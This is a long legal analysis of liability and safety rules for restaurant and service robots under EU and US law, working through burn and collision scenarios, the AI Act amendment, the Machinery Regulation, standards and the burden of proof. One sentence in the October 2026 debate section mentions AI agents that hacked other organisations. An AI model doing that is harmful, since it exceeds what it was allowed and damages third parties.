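Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission does not reduce the maker's liability, so the maker cannot reduce what it owes the boy by blaming the restaurant for putting the soup on an open tray. If the court values his injuries at 20,000 euros and thinks the restaurant mostly to blame, the maker still owes him 20,000 and must pursue the restaurant for its share under national law. A court can reduce the award for the victim's own fault or the fault of anyone "for whom the injured person is responsible". A child is not responsible for a parent, so on this wording a parent's carelessness should not reduce the boy's award. The court in Chaozhou that halved a family's compensation for poor supervision could not have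 done so under this rule. National law decides whether the boy's own conduct counts, so the difference between German and French courts over young children remains.

An update could strengthen the case. Suppose that in 2028 the maker wants fewer spills and sends out software that makes the robot brake half as hard. At one metre per second, its stopping distance grows from 70 centimetres to 1.2 metres. If a child steps out one metre ahead, the robot hits the child at about 0.45 metres per second, whereas it would have stopped 30 centimetres short with the old software. The maker can no longer defend itself by saying that the robot was safe when sold. It can truthfully say that gentler braking spills less soup, and the court would have to weigh the danger of spills against the danger of collisions. But the family can easily answer that if the update had also halved the speed, the robot would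 have stopped in 35 centimetres with the same gentle braking.

Suppose the maker had sold this robot in 2024. Under the 1985 rules, it may defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when it put the robot into circulation. The family would have to persuade the court that the update was a substantial modification or a product in its own right. The first argument depends on the maker's original risk assessment, which the family has probably never seen. If that assessment already allowed for a stopping distance of 1.2 metres, the maker foresaw the change, and the modification was not substantial. Two children with identical burns from identical software could therefore have different claims because one restaurant bought its robot three years earlier.

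### Which countries have passed their laws

Article 22 gives the member states until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed the new Product Liability Act on 8 October, and the Federal Law Gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Nicolas (2026) notes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the act takes effect on 9 December and is Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability law since 1989.

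Austria will almost certainly be late in transposing the directive. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, the consultation closed on 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky found that the government had still not introduced a bill. The draft would replace the whole Act of 1988 and cover products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If parliament keeps that date and passes the law in the spring, the law would also apply to robots sold between that date and its passage.

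In France, the Paris Bar examined the planned legislation in March in its *Rapport sur le projet de transposition en droit français de la directive* (2026), and the deputy Sacha Houlié asked the justice minister how the government intended to implement the Directive (Houlié, in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*). On 20 October ActuIA still described the Directive as awaiting implementation. It is unclear whether France has acted since then, or what state Italy's legislation is in.

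When a state is late to implement a directive, customers have no rights under it against a private company until the state does so. A diner in Vienna burned by a robot that the maker first sold on 10 December would have to sue under the old Austrian Act. The court must interpret that Act in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. This may help the diner argue that software is a product, but it probably cannot create a disclosure duty that the Act does not contain. In theory, the diner could also claim damages from the Austrian state for its delay.

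### Criticisms and replies

German businesses object mainly to the cost. *Product liability extended*, by DIHK, the national association of chambers of commerce, expects more litigation and points to the new disclosure duties and the lack of any cap on liability. Germany's old Act capped a maker's total liability for personal injuries from one defect at 85 million euros. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents the German states, raised concerns about the burden on makers, especially of components, and on businesses that become liable for the first time. For restaurant robots, losing the cap seems minor, because burns happen one at a time and it would take thousands of victims to reach it. Component makers have a stronger objection, since a small software firm may now face claims from people it has never dealt with. Its defence is also narrow, because it must show that the defect came from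 the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions.

According to EU Reporter, the Commission has replied that the rules lighten the burden of proof only for victims who face excessive difficulties, such as technical or scientific complexity. That fairly describes only one of several presumptions. A maker that withholds its logs faces a presumption even in a simple case.

Makers also worry about having to disclose their code. Judges can restrict access to trade secrets, but a claimant's expert will still need to see some of the material. A maker that has sold 8,000 identical robots will be cautious about what it discloses in a case over one burn, and may prefer to settle. Settling is not a bad outcome for the injured customer, but it delays the judgments that would clarify what "likely" and "excessive difficulties" mean. Article 19 requires member states to publish the final judgments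 of their appeal courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database, but this will help only if cases reach a final judgment on appeal.

For customers, the more serious objection is that the Directive covers the manufacturer but not the business that put the soup on the tray. National law already covers careless restaurants, but without the Directive's disclosure duty or presumptions. On 6 October 2025, the Commission formally withdrew its separate proposal to ease fault claims involving AI (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). A family in Cologne therefore gets more help proving its case against a manufacturer in Shenzhen than against the restaurant where the boy was burned.

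## EU safety law for service robots: the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and technical standards

The Product Liability Directive governs who pays after a robot has hurt someone. Two EU regulations, the AI Act of 2024 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023, are meant to prevent such injuries. They bind companies directly, without national legislation, but neither gives an injured customer a claim for damages. Public authorities enforce them by ordering a maker to fix or recall a robot, or by imposing fines that go to the state.

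A breach can still help the customer in court, either by triggering the Directive's presumption that the robot was defective or by supporting a claim under national fault law. In France, breaking a legal duty is itself a fault. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who culpably breaks a law that protects individuals is liable for the resulting harm, and courts usually infer carelessness from the breach. Not every safety rule counts as such a law. In *Schmitt* (2017), a case about defective breast implants, the Court of Justice held that EU rules on inspecting medical devices exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether a patient could sue the inspection body for breaking them.

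### Is a restaurant robot high-risk?

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as one example. Under Article 6(1), AI in products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that law must require an independent body to assess the product. The Machinery Regulation, which covers tray robots, scrubbers and humanoids, is on the list.

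The first condition depends on what the AI does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The term now covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that serves only efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger people. A neural network that recognises people so that the robot can stop is plainly a safety component, while software that chats with diners is not. Route planning is harder to classify because its purpose is efficiency, but a faulty planner could steer the robot into a toddler. The planner would probably count as a safety component unless a separate function stops the robot whatever the planner does.

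That separate function may not be AI, for example if it follows a fixed rule that halts the robot whenever its lidar measures a distance of less than 40 centimetres.

The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a safety component, which covers only parts sold separately. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat only the AI Act's definition as relevant to classification. The guidelines date from May 2026, before the amendment, and create no obligations of their own, as Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out.

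Most service robots will not meet the second condition. Under Article 25 of the Machinery Regulation, officially *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the maker of an ordinary machine assesses it without outside help. Only a few categories require an independent assessor, called a notified body. Two of them concern AI that performs safety functions and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

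It is disputed whether a network that stopped learning before it left the factory is "self-evolving". The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* adopts a working definition that includes models trained before use. The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the same view, even for models "frozen" after training. Both organisations sell assessments, so they benefit from a broad reading, but there is a good argument for it, since a frozen network is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

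The wording favours the narrow reading. The Regulation requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, and mentions a learning phase during which settings might change. Neither passage makes much sense for a model that no longer changes. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious maker will still go to a notified body.

A tray robot that relies on a trained network to avoid people is high-risk on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it is high-risk only if the network keeps learning in the restaurant. A robot whose protective stop uses a fixed rule probably isn't high-risk on either reading. The press has not named the maker of the robot in the Korean burn case or described its software, so that robot could belong to any of these groups.

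The robot's Wi-Fi doesn't change the result. EU radio equipment law is also in Annex I, but since July, an independent assessment required only because of non-safety risks, such as radio interference, no longer counts.

### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Until July, EU law was set to require high-risk AI systems in machines to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amending act moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The only parts of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products are Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing, Articles 102 to 112, and some provisions on supervised test schemes. The Act's main duties on risk management, logging and human oversight therefore no longer apply directly to robots. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace risks, concludes that a machine maker will in principle not need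 a separate assessment under the AI Act.

Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the legislature. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The other date reported in the press, 2 December 2027, applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment software and emotion recognition. A greeter robot that reads shoppers' emotions from their faces could therefore be high-risk from December 2027 because of that function, not because of how it drives.

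According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online commentary, the amendment moves the protection rather than dropping it. A comparison of the duties most relevant to an accident shows that this is true of the maker's duties but not of the store's.

| Duty in the AI Act | What it would mean for a tray robot | Must the Machinery Regulation reflect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9, maker) | Identify and reduce foreseeable dangers, and consider the effect on children | Yes |
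| Logging (Articles 12 and 19, maker) | Record events automatically and keep the logs for at least six months | Yes |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73, maker) | Collect data on robots in use and report serious injuries to the authorities | Yes |
| Careful use (Article 26, store) | Follow the instructions, assign trained supervisors, suspend a dangerous robot, report serious incidents and keep logs for at least six months | No |

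The AI Act calls the maker the provider and the store the deployer. The deployer's duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*, are not among the provisions that still apply to machinery, nor among those that the Commission must carry over. The omission is probably deliberate, because the Commission may add only requirements for the design and construction of machines, which restaurants don't do. Article 26 would have required a store to choose supervisors with the necessary "competence, training and authority", a duty relevant to the Cupertino restaurant where three employees apparently couldn't use the kill switch.

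A customer in Cologne therefore cannot argue that a restaurant broke Article 26 by leaving its tray robot unwatched. The customer could still cite the article as a description of careful practice, but the restaurant would answer that the EU legislature chose not to apply it. The Machinery Regulation lets member states make their own rules to protect people while machines are in use, so a national legislature could require restaurants to supervise their robots.

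Article 4 of the AI Act requires businesses that use AI to support their staff's understanding of it. This duty applies to AI systems generally, but it isn't on the amendment's short list of provisions for high-risk AI in machinery. Read literally, the amendment oddly gives a restaurant this duty only if its robot is not high-risk.

Under the AI Act's transitional rule, a high-risk model that was on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale if its design is unchanged, and the rule also covers new units of that model. The Product Liability Directive instead applies its cutoff date to each individual machine. Whether a robot model first sold in 2026 will have to meet the new AI requirements in 2029 depends on how the Commission drafts the delegated acts, and it does not appear to have adopted any yet.

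### What the Machinery Regulation demands from January 2027

For most restaurant robots, the Machinery Regulation matters more than the AI Act because it applies whether or not the robot is high-risk. From 20 January 2027, it replaces a 2006 directive. Robots lawfully placed on the market before then can stay on sale and in use. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, identifies the regulation's new provisions on autonomy, self-evolving systems and contact between people and robots as a central feature.

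The maker must assess the risks of both the intended use and any misuse that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour. It must then address those risks in a fixed order, first removing hazards through design, then guarding against what remains, and only then warning users. A maker that could have enclosed the robot's trays can't meet this duty by warning about hot soup in the manual.

Several requirements in the Regulation's Annex III bear directly on service robots:

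- A mobile machine that works without a driver must either operate in an enclosed zone or detect people, animals and obstacles near it. A restaurant aisle isn't an enclosed zone, so a tray robot has to detect people.
- It must be able to slow down and stop safely under every load and speed the maker allows. A maker that permits 40 kilograms and one metre per second has to show that the robot stops safely at that combination.
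- Where relevant, it must let a supervisor receive alerts and stop it remotely, and it must not run while that function is off.
- Makers must take steps to protect people from hot material that a machine might eject.

The supervision rule covers how the robot is built. The robot must be able to alert somebody, perhaps through a tablet at the till, but the rule doesn't require the restaurant to have anyone watching the tablet.

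Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and someone must be able to correct them at all times. No machine may change its own settings during a learning phase in a way that could create a hazard. For example, a robot that learned a shortcut past the toilets would break this rule if the shortcut endangered people coming out. Such machines must record data on their safety decisions, which must be kept for a year. The Regulation provides for these records solely so that makers can prove conformity to the authorities, which gives a maker an argument against handing them to an injured customer.

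Even where a notified body must assess AI built into a machine, the requirement applies "in respect only of those systems". The assessor may therefore examine the network that recognises people but not the robot's open trays.

The Regulation also defines "substantial modification". Its definition applies to machinery in place of the Directive's, which covers only products whose safety rules don't define the term. A change to a robot is a substantial modification if the maker neither foresaw nor planned it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new guards, protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Bolting a tall soup rack onto a restaurant's robot could easily meet this test, because the robot may now tip over. If the change meets the test, the restaurant that made it takes on the maker's duties under the Regulation.

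The definition of substantial modification is less helpful to a customer who blames an update from the robot's maker. If the maker sends out software that halves the robot's braking, the change seems not to be a substantial modification, because the maker planned it. A claimant relying on such an update to bring a robot from 2024 under the new liability rules would do better to argue that the update was itself a product.

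The requirement on hot material could change the Cologne version of the burn case. If the family can show that the open trays broke this rule against ejecting hot material, the court will presume the defect they would otherwise have to prove. The maker would reply that the rule covers materials that machines process, such as molten plastic, not a bowl that a waiter put on a shelf, and that soup spills and isn't ejected. The family can point to another rule, that nothing a machine holds may fall or be ejected. Nobody seems to have tested these arguments on a serving robot, but the rules are worded broadly enough to make them worth trying. The 2006 directive contains very similar rules, so a family could use those even for a robot sold in the last weeks of 2026.

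### Technical standards

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set goals, and technical standards describe ways to reach them. Standards are voluntary, but under Article 20 of the Regulation, a machine that meets a harmonised standard listed by the Commission in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization, is the main standard for the robot itself. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants that fetch and carry, and the draft of its successor refers to service robots generally. The EU listed the 2014 edition under the old machinery directive, but listing under the new Regulation is a separate step. The standard covers hazards from sharp edges to loss of balance and specifies how reliable each safety function must be.

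Engineers often express reliability as a performance level. Level d, the second highest, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. If South Korea's roughly 8,000 serving robots each ran ten hours a day, they would operate for about 29 million hours a year and could have up to 29 dangerous failures, even at level d. These figures cover only equipment faults, so they exclude cases where a working lidar misses an arm above its scanning plane.

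ISO 31101, published in 2023, applies to the business that runs the robot. It describes a safety management system in which the business assesses the risks in its own premises, trains staff, records incidents and corrects what went wrong. A restaurant that follows it still has to judge for itself whether a particular aisle is too narrow. UL 3300 is the North American standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, a group that includes tray carriers and greeters. It covers fire, electric shock and collisions.

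The best-known limits on contact force come from factories. ISO/TS 15066 (2016) set them for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, and ISO moved them into its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. The limit for the lower leg is 130 newtons for steady pressure and twice that for a brief impact. For a collision, the method treats the body as a spring and estimates the peak force as

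*F* = *v*√(*μk*), where *μ* = *m*₁*m*₂/(*m*₁ + *m*₂).

Here *v* is the speed at impact, *k* is the stiffness of the contact, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the moving masses of the robot and the person. For a standing adult's lower leg, the specification uses a stiffness of 60 newtons per millimetre and a mass of 75 kilograms. If a hard-shelled robot weighing 60 kilograms with its load hits the leg at one metre per second, the estimated force is about 1,400 newtons, more than five times the limit. To stay within the limit, the robot would have to slow to about 0.18 metres per second before touching anyone. With a soft bumper that has a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, the force at half a metre per second falls to about 196 newtons, which is within the limit, but the force at one metre per second is still too high.

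This is a rough estimate, since the method was designed for robot arms. It is also a poor guide to children, because researchers derived the pressure limits from tests of when adults begin to feel pain. The specification allows no contact with the face, skull or forehead, which on a toddler may be level with the robot's trays. The limits also do not cover burns, so a robot that bumps a child within the limits can still spill hot soup on the child's arm.

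### What compliance proves in court

In the EU, a maker can have to pay for an injury even if its robot meets every legal requirement, because the robot can still lack the safety that people are entitled to expect. The CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements, is weak evidence on its own because the makers of most robots apply it without any outside check. Certification by a notified body is stronger evidence, but only for the parts the body examined.

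A maker has a defence if a defect came from complying with legal requirements. Following ISO 13482 does not qualify, because the law does not require makers to follow it.

Standards help the maker more when the customer relies on a breach of safety law. If the robot met a harmonised standard on detecting people, the maker can invoke the presumption of conformity, and the customer will need evidence that the robot still fell short of the legal requirement. CCTV showing it roll into a child in clear view might be enough. Departing from a voluntary standard does not trigger the Directive's presumption of defect, which requires the breach of a mandatory rule. The departure is still useful evidence, because the maker then has to explain how else it made the robot safe.

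The breached rule must also be meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A missing address on the robot's label breaches the Machinery Regulation but has nothing to do with a burn. The Directive's recitals do, however, extend the presumption to products that lack the logging functions the law requires. Once the AI requirements apply, a maker that leaves out those functions could therefore face a presumption that its robot was defective.

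The United States has no counterpart to the Machinery Regulation, and no federal safety standard appears to be written for restaurant robots. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. Compliance is only evidence that the product was not defective. Texas law presumes that a maker is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. Certification to UL 3300 does not create this presumption because the standard is voluntary.

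Most U.S. courts let a jury hear whether a robot met industry standards and decide how much weight to give that evidence. Pennsylvania is an exception. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a case about a worker who fell through a scaffold platform, the state's supreme court upheld the exclusion of evidence that the maker had complied with industry standards, reasoning that strict liability concerns the product, not the maker's conduct. A robot maker sued there could find its certificate inadmissible.

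A technical standard gives a claimant's expert a benchmark for assessing a robot. The widow in *Jauregui* lost partly because she could not show that the truck system's limits departed from industry norms. A diner whose expert can identify a clause of UL 3300 that the robot fails has a better chance of winning, but could still lose.

Many states treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself if the statute is meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. Arizona requires delivery companies to monitor their robots, so Trudy Perez may be able to rely on that statute in her suit against Starship if nobody was monitoring the robot that knocked her down. She would still have to prove that a human monitor could have stopped it in time.

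A robot's safety certificates give a store or restaurant limited help against an injury claim. Choosing a robot certified to UL 3300 is good evidence that the business chose carefully, but the certification doesn't cover where the business sent the robot or what staff put on it. ISO 31101 does address how a business runs its robots, so a customer's lawyer can use it as a list of questions the manager should have asked.

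## Proving fault when nobody saw what the robot sensed

A manager can testify about staff training and who loaded the tray, but only the robot's data can show what it detected in the second before it hit someone. The customer almost never has this data. Several companies hold it, and some of it lasts only days.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
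| Camera footage | The store, or the mall's landlord | Speed, distance, where the customer was looking | The recorder overwrites it after days or weeks |
| Sensor data and event log | The maker, sometimes a rental firm, with a copy in the robot | What the robot measured, and when it braked | The robot overwrites it, probably starting with camera images |
| Software version | The maker | Whether an update changed the robot's behaviour | The next update replaces it on the robot |
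| Map, routes and speed setting | The store's tablet or the supplier's server | What staff chose | Staff move a table and edit the map |
| Remote-operator records | Whoever monitors the robots | Alerts, commands, who was on duty | The operator deletes them on its own schedule |

The robot's own data is the most useful evidence and the easiest to lose. A simple lidar that takes 1,000 measurements ten times a second, at four bytes each, produces about 1.4 gigabytes in a ten-hour day, so a robot could store weeks of it. A depth camera that takes 30 images a second at 640 by 480 pixels, with two bytes per pixel, produces about 660 gigabytes in the same day before compression. Makers therefore have a reason to save images only around an event, such as a bump or an emergency stop. But a robot that fails to detect a child may not register an event, and would then save no images when they matter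 most.

American law requires a business to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, as it should after a robot spills soup on a child. But in federal court, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it, and an automatic overwrite seldom proves intent. State rules vary. The maker may not know about the accident. A careful lawyer therefore writes within days to the store, the maker and any rental or monitoring firm, identifies the robot and the minute of the collision, and asks the store to stop using the robot until someone has copied its memory.

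European customers usually have less time to secure footage, because data protection authorities there expect most stores to delete it after a few days and to justify keeping it beyond 72 hours. But the General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for a copy of footage that shows them, and require the store to keep it if they need it for a legal claim. These rights may not cover a robot's log that records the customer only as an unnamed obstacle. German and French courts can appoint an expert to examine the robot before any lawsuit starts.

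### Inferring carelessness from the accident

A customer without these records can sometimes use the accident alone as evidence of negligence, under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). The doctrine comes from the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. The victim could not say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court accepted the fall as evidence of negligence.

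American courts traditionally set three conditions for using res ipsa loquitur. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, its cause must have been under the defendant's exclusive control, and the victim must not have contributed to it. Many states have relaxed the last condition since they began dividing blame by percentages. In most states, if a customer meets the conditions, the case goes to a jury, which may infer negligence but doesn't have to. In a few, the court presumes negligence until the defendant rebuts it. The malfunction rule in product claims works similarly but leads to a finding of defect, while a customer can also use res ipsa against a restaurant.

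Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that legal scholars have exaggerated how hard robot accidents are to judge. Casey compares a robot's software to Boadle's warehouse, which nobody had to search before inferring carelessness. Robots also record their surroundings in detail, because they need sensors to move. Casey's main evidence comes from California, which requires companies that test self-driving cars to report collisions. Of at least 120 accidents between 2014 and September 2018, 86 involved cars driving themselves. By Casey's account, the authorities determined fault in every one without access to the code, and according to the reports, the self-driving system was at fault in only two. Where the cause remains unknown, Casey would let the jury infer fault unless the maker produces evidence that clears it, which gives the company holding the log a reason to disclose it.

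These figures are a weak guide to restaurants. Casey's examples include human drivers who ran into the back of a waiting or slow-moving car, and traffic law makes fault easy to assign in such cases. No similar code sets the right of way between a serving robot and a small child. The companies also filed the California reports themselves, while restaurants don't have to file any. If a log shows a robot rolling towards a seated diner for four seconds, a lawyer can put it before a jury as ordinary circumstantial evidence without relying on res ipsa, which matters mainly when the log is missing or nobody can interpret it.

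The condition of exclusive control is harder to meet, because the store, the maker and other customers can all affect what a robot does. Suppose that in 100 collisions, a tray robot runs into a diner who is sitting still. The restaurant's carelessness alone caused 40 of them, perhaps because staff never wiped the lidar, the maker's carelessness alone caused 45, and nobody was to blame for the other 15. Someone was careless in 85 of the 100 collisions, but the chance that the restaurant was careless is only 40 percent, and the chance for the maker is 45 percent, so the customer cannot show that either was more likely than not at fault.

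The inference of negligence is even weaker when other customers can interfere with the robot. In *Larson v. St. Francis Hotel* (1948), a California court refused to apply res ipsa against a hotel after an armchair fell onto a pedestrian, because guests had at least partial control of the furniture. A restaurant could make the same argument if diners pushed or leaned on its robot.

Casey's reply draws on the torts scholar William Prosser, who thought the exclusive control test misleading. If a car's axle suddenly breaks, the driver was in control, but we would naturally infer that the supplier was negligent. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the evidence must instead sufficiently eliminate other people's conduct as the cause. This is a better test, and it helps a customer know what evidence to look for. Footage in which nobody touches the robot rules out the other diners, and a record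 of clean sensors shifts suspicion from the restaurant to the maker. A customer who rules out the alternatives will therefore often have a good case against the maker and none against the restaurant.

An escalator case offers a way around this. In *Colmenares Vivas v. Sun Alliance* (1986), passengers fell when a handrail at San Juan's airport stopped while the steps kept moving. A contractor maintained the escalator, but the federal appeals court treated the airport authority as being in control because it could not delegate its duty to keep a public area safe. In a state that takes the same view of a restaurant's duty, a customer could use this argument against a restaurant that rents its robot. Suing everyone at once is less promising. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's supreme court required all the doctors and nurses who had handled an unconscious patient to explain his injury,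 but other courts have mostly confined that approach to hospitals.

English courts also recognise the doctrine and have been fairly generous to shoppers. In *Ward v Tesco Stores* (1976), a customer slipped on spilled yoghurt, and the Court of Appeal expected the supermarket to explain how this could have happened without carelessness. Tesco could not show when staff had last cleaned the floor, and it lost.

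In the Korean ginger tea case, by contrast, the customer lost. She said the lid had come off when she tilted the cup in her car, and she sought about 260,000 won for medical costs and 10 million won for pain and distress. The café sued first, asking the Suwon District Court to declare that it owed her nothing, and the court did so on 8 July 2026. According to Korean Law Demystified!, she had no evidence that an employee had failed to secure the lid, and the court thought it unnatural that she had waited about four hours to report the burn. An American court would probably have refused to apply res ipsa as well, because the cup had left the café's control. A diner who goes home before reporting a collision with a robot risks the same suspicion, and gives the recorder more time to overwrite the footage.

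The family in the Korean burn case may not need any such inference against the restaurant, because the uncovered soup is direct evidence of the carelessness they allege.

### When the robot failed to perceive a child

Sometimes even a full set of records leaves the cause unclear. In *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (2022), Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre work through three invented accidents to find out what an expert could prove. They assume that the claim is against a supplier of the AI, which makes the claimant's task hard, but also that the defendant cooperates and hands over its documents and logs.

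In one accident, a street-cleaning robot hits a pram parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. In another, a delivery drone lands on a child who has run towards it. In a third, a school robot fails to perceive a child with darker skin, hits the child and breaks the child's glasses. A negligence claim over the school robot would have to identify which party's carelessness caused the blow.

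The expert would check whether the child appears on the robot's list of detected objects. If not, the expert would examine the control commands to see whether the robot moved because it had missed the child. The raw sensor data might also rule out a jammed camera. This evidence could be enough for an initial case, but the expert would still have to exclude other explanations, such as unexpected behaviour by the child or a supervisor. In the pram case, the expert would have to exclude the possibility that the brake was off and the pram rolled into the robot.

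This analysis can fail at several points. Some robots use a single neural network to turn sensor data into motor commands, so they have no readable list of detected objects. A robot that adapts to the people around it may have behaved in a way its supplier could not foresee. The defendant may also show that the same robot stops correctly in an almost identical scene with slightly different light. Proving that the robot missed an obstacle also doesn't show who was careless. For the pram, Fernández Llorca and colleagues list as possible causes an update that made the robot ignore uncertain obstacles, a late safety fix from the supplier, an operator that never installed the fix, and a remote supervisor who wasn't paying attention.

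The study probably overstates the difficulty of proving causation. Its test is whether an expert can establish a clear causal link, but an American claimant only has to show that one is more likely than not. The expert also often doesn't need to explain why the network failed. Suppose a tray robot travels at one metre per second and needs 0.7 metres to stop. If the log records a child standing 1.5 metres ahead and no braking, a robot that had recognised the child would have stopped in time. The defendant's demonstration in different light doesn't rebut this. A fairer test is to replay the recorded data through the software version that was running at the time. If the network's output depends on what it processed earlier, the expert also needs its internal state at that moment, which the robot may not have saved.

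Carelessness is harder to prove, because even a thoroughly tested network will fail to detect some children. An expert's proof that the robot failed to detect the child can even weaken a claim against a restaurant, because the restaurant did not train the network and the blame shifts to the maker. The customer then needs evidence of something the restaurant did, such as ignoring alerts or earlier near misses. In the study's example, a court would probably reject a claim against the school because the robot was meant to work without a teacher's supervision. A restaurant could try the same defence, but it would be harder to make if the robot's manual, like Bear Robotics', tells staff to watch the robot at busy times.

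### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that never became law, would have eased the burden of proof in fault claims. It accompanied the new product liability rules, which contain their own presumptions for claims against makers. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496* reproduces the proposal's articles, two of which are most relevant here.

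Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider or the user (the store) of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it if the claim was plausible. An injured person could have applied for such an order before suing if they had asked for the evidence and been refused. Claimants could also have obtained an order to preserve evidence, which would have been valuable where a recorder overwrites itself in three days. If a defendant disobeyed an order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

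Article 4 dealt with causation. The court would have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did, or failed to do, under three conditions:

- the claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3
- the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the AI's output
- the claimant had proved that the output caused the harm

Suppose a restaurant's staff knew that its robot had clipped three chairs that week but kept using it, and the robot then hit a diner. The diner would have had to prove that continuing to use the robot was careless, and that its failure to stop caused the injury. The court would then have presumed that the carelessness led to the failure to stop, and the restaurant could have tried to disprove that link. According to a European Parliament summary, the claimant still had to prove the defendant's fault.

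The proposal would have helped customers injured by restaurant robots less than its title suggests. Most tray robots are probably not high-risk, and the disclosure duty would not have applied to those. For them, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal also would not have helped much in claims about open soup bowls, because a bowl without a lid is not the output of an AI system.

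### The withdrawal and the October 2026 debate

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. Parliament's internal market committee also considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the proposal, had defended it as a way to combine 27 national liability laws, Stieffatre reports in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. That December, Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by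 EU lawmakers*, expected that decision to end the proposal for good.

The European Parliament discussed the withdrawn AI liability directive in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council", which represents national governments, and had expected no early agreement. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already address some of the same issues, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. The Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. But Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, according to Stanciuc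 (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kokalari also warned that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones.

Critics answer that the AI Act punishes companies without compensating anyone. The Socialist Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said that even with its fines, victims still have difficulty proving fault and causation (Soares). The division doesn't strictly follow party lines. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, counts Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

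Much of this argument stems from recent incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations, and it fits service robots badly. Van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. EU law already treats a robot's maker the same way, but it lacks help for someone suing the business that used the robot. Kokalari's argument is also weaker for robots, because the July 2026 amendment removed most of the AI Act's direct duties for machinery.

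### Suing a European restaurant without the directive

Baker McKenzie notes that without the directive, national law governs fault claims over AI. The loss to customers varies by country. In France, the keeper of a robot is usually liable without fault, so a presumption about the effects of fault would have added little.

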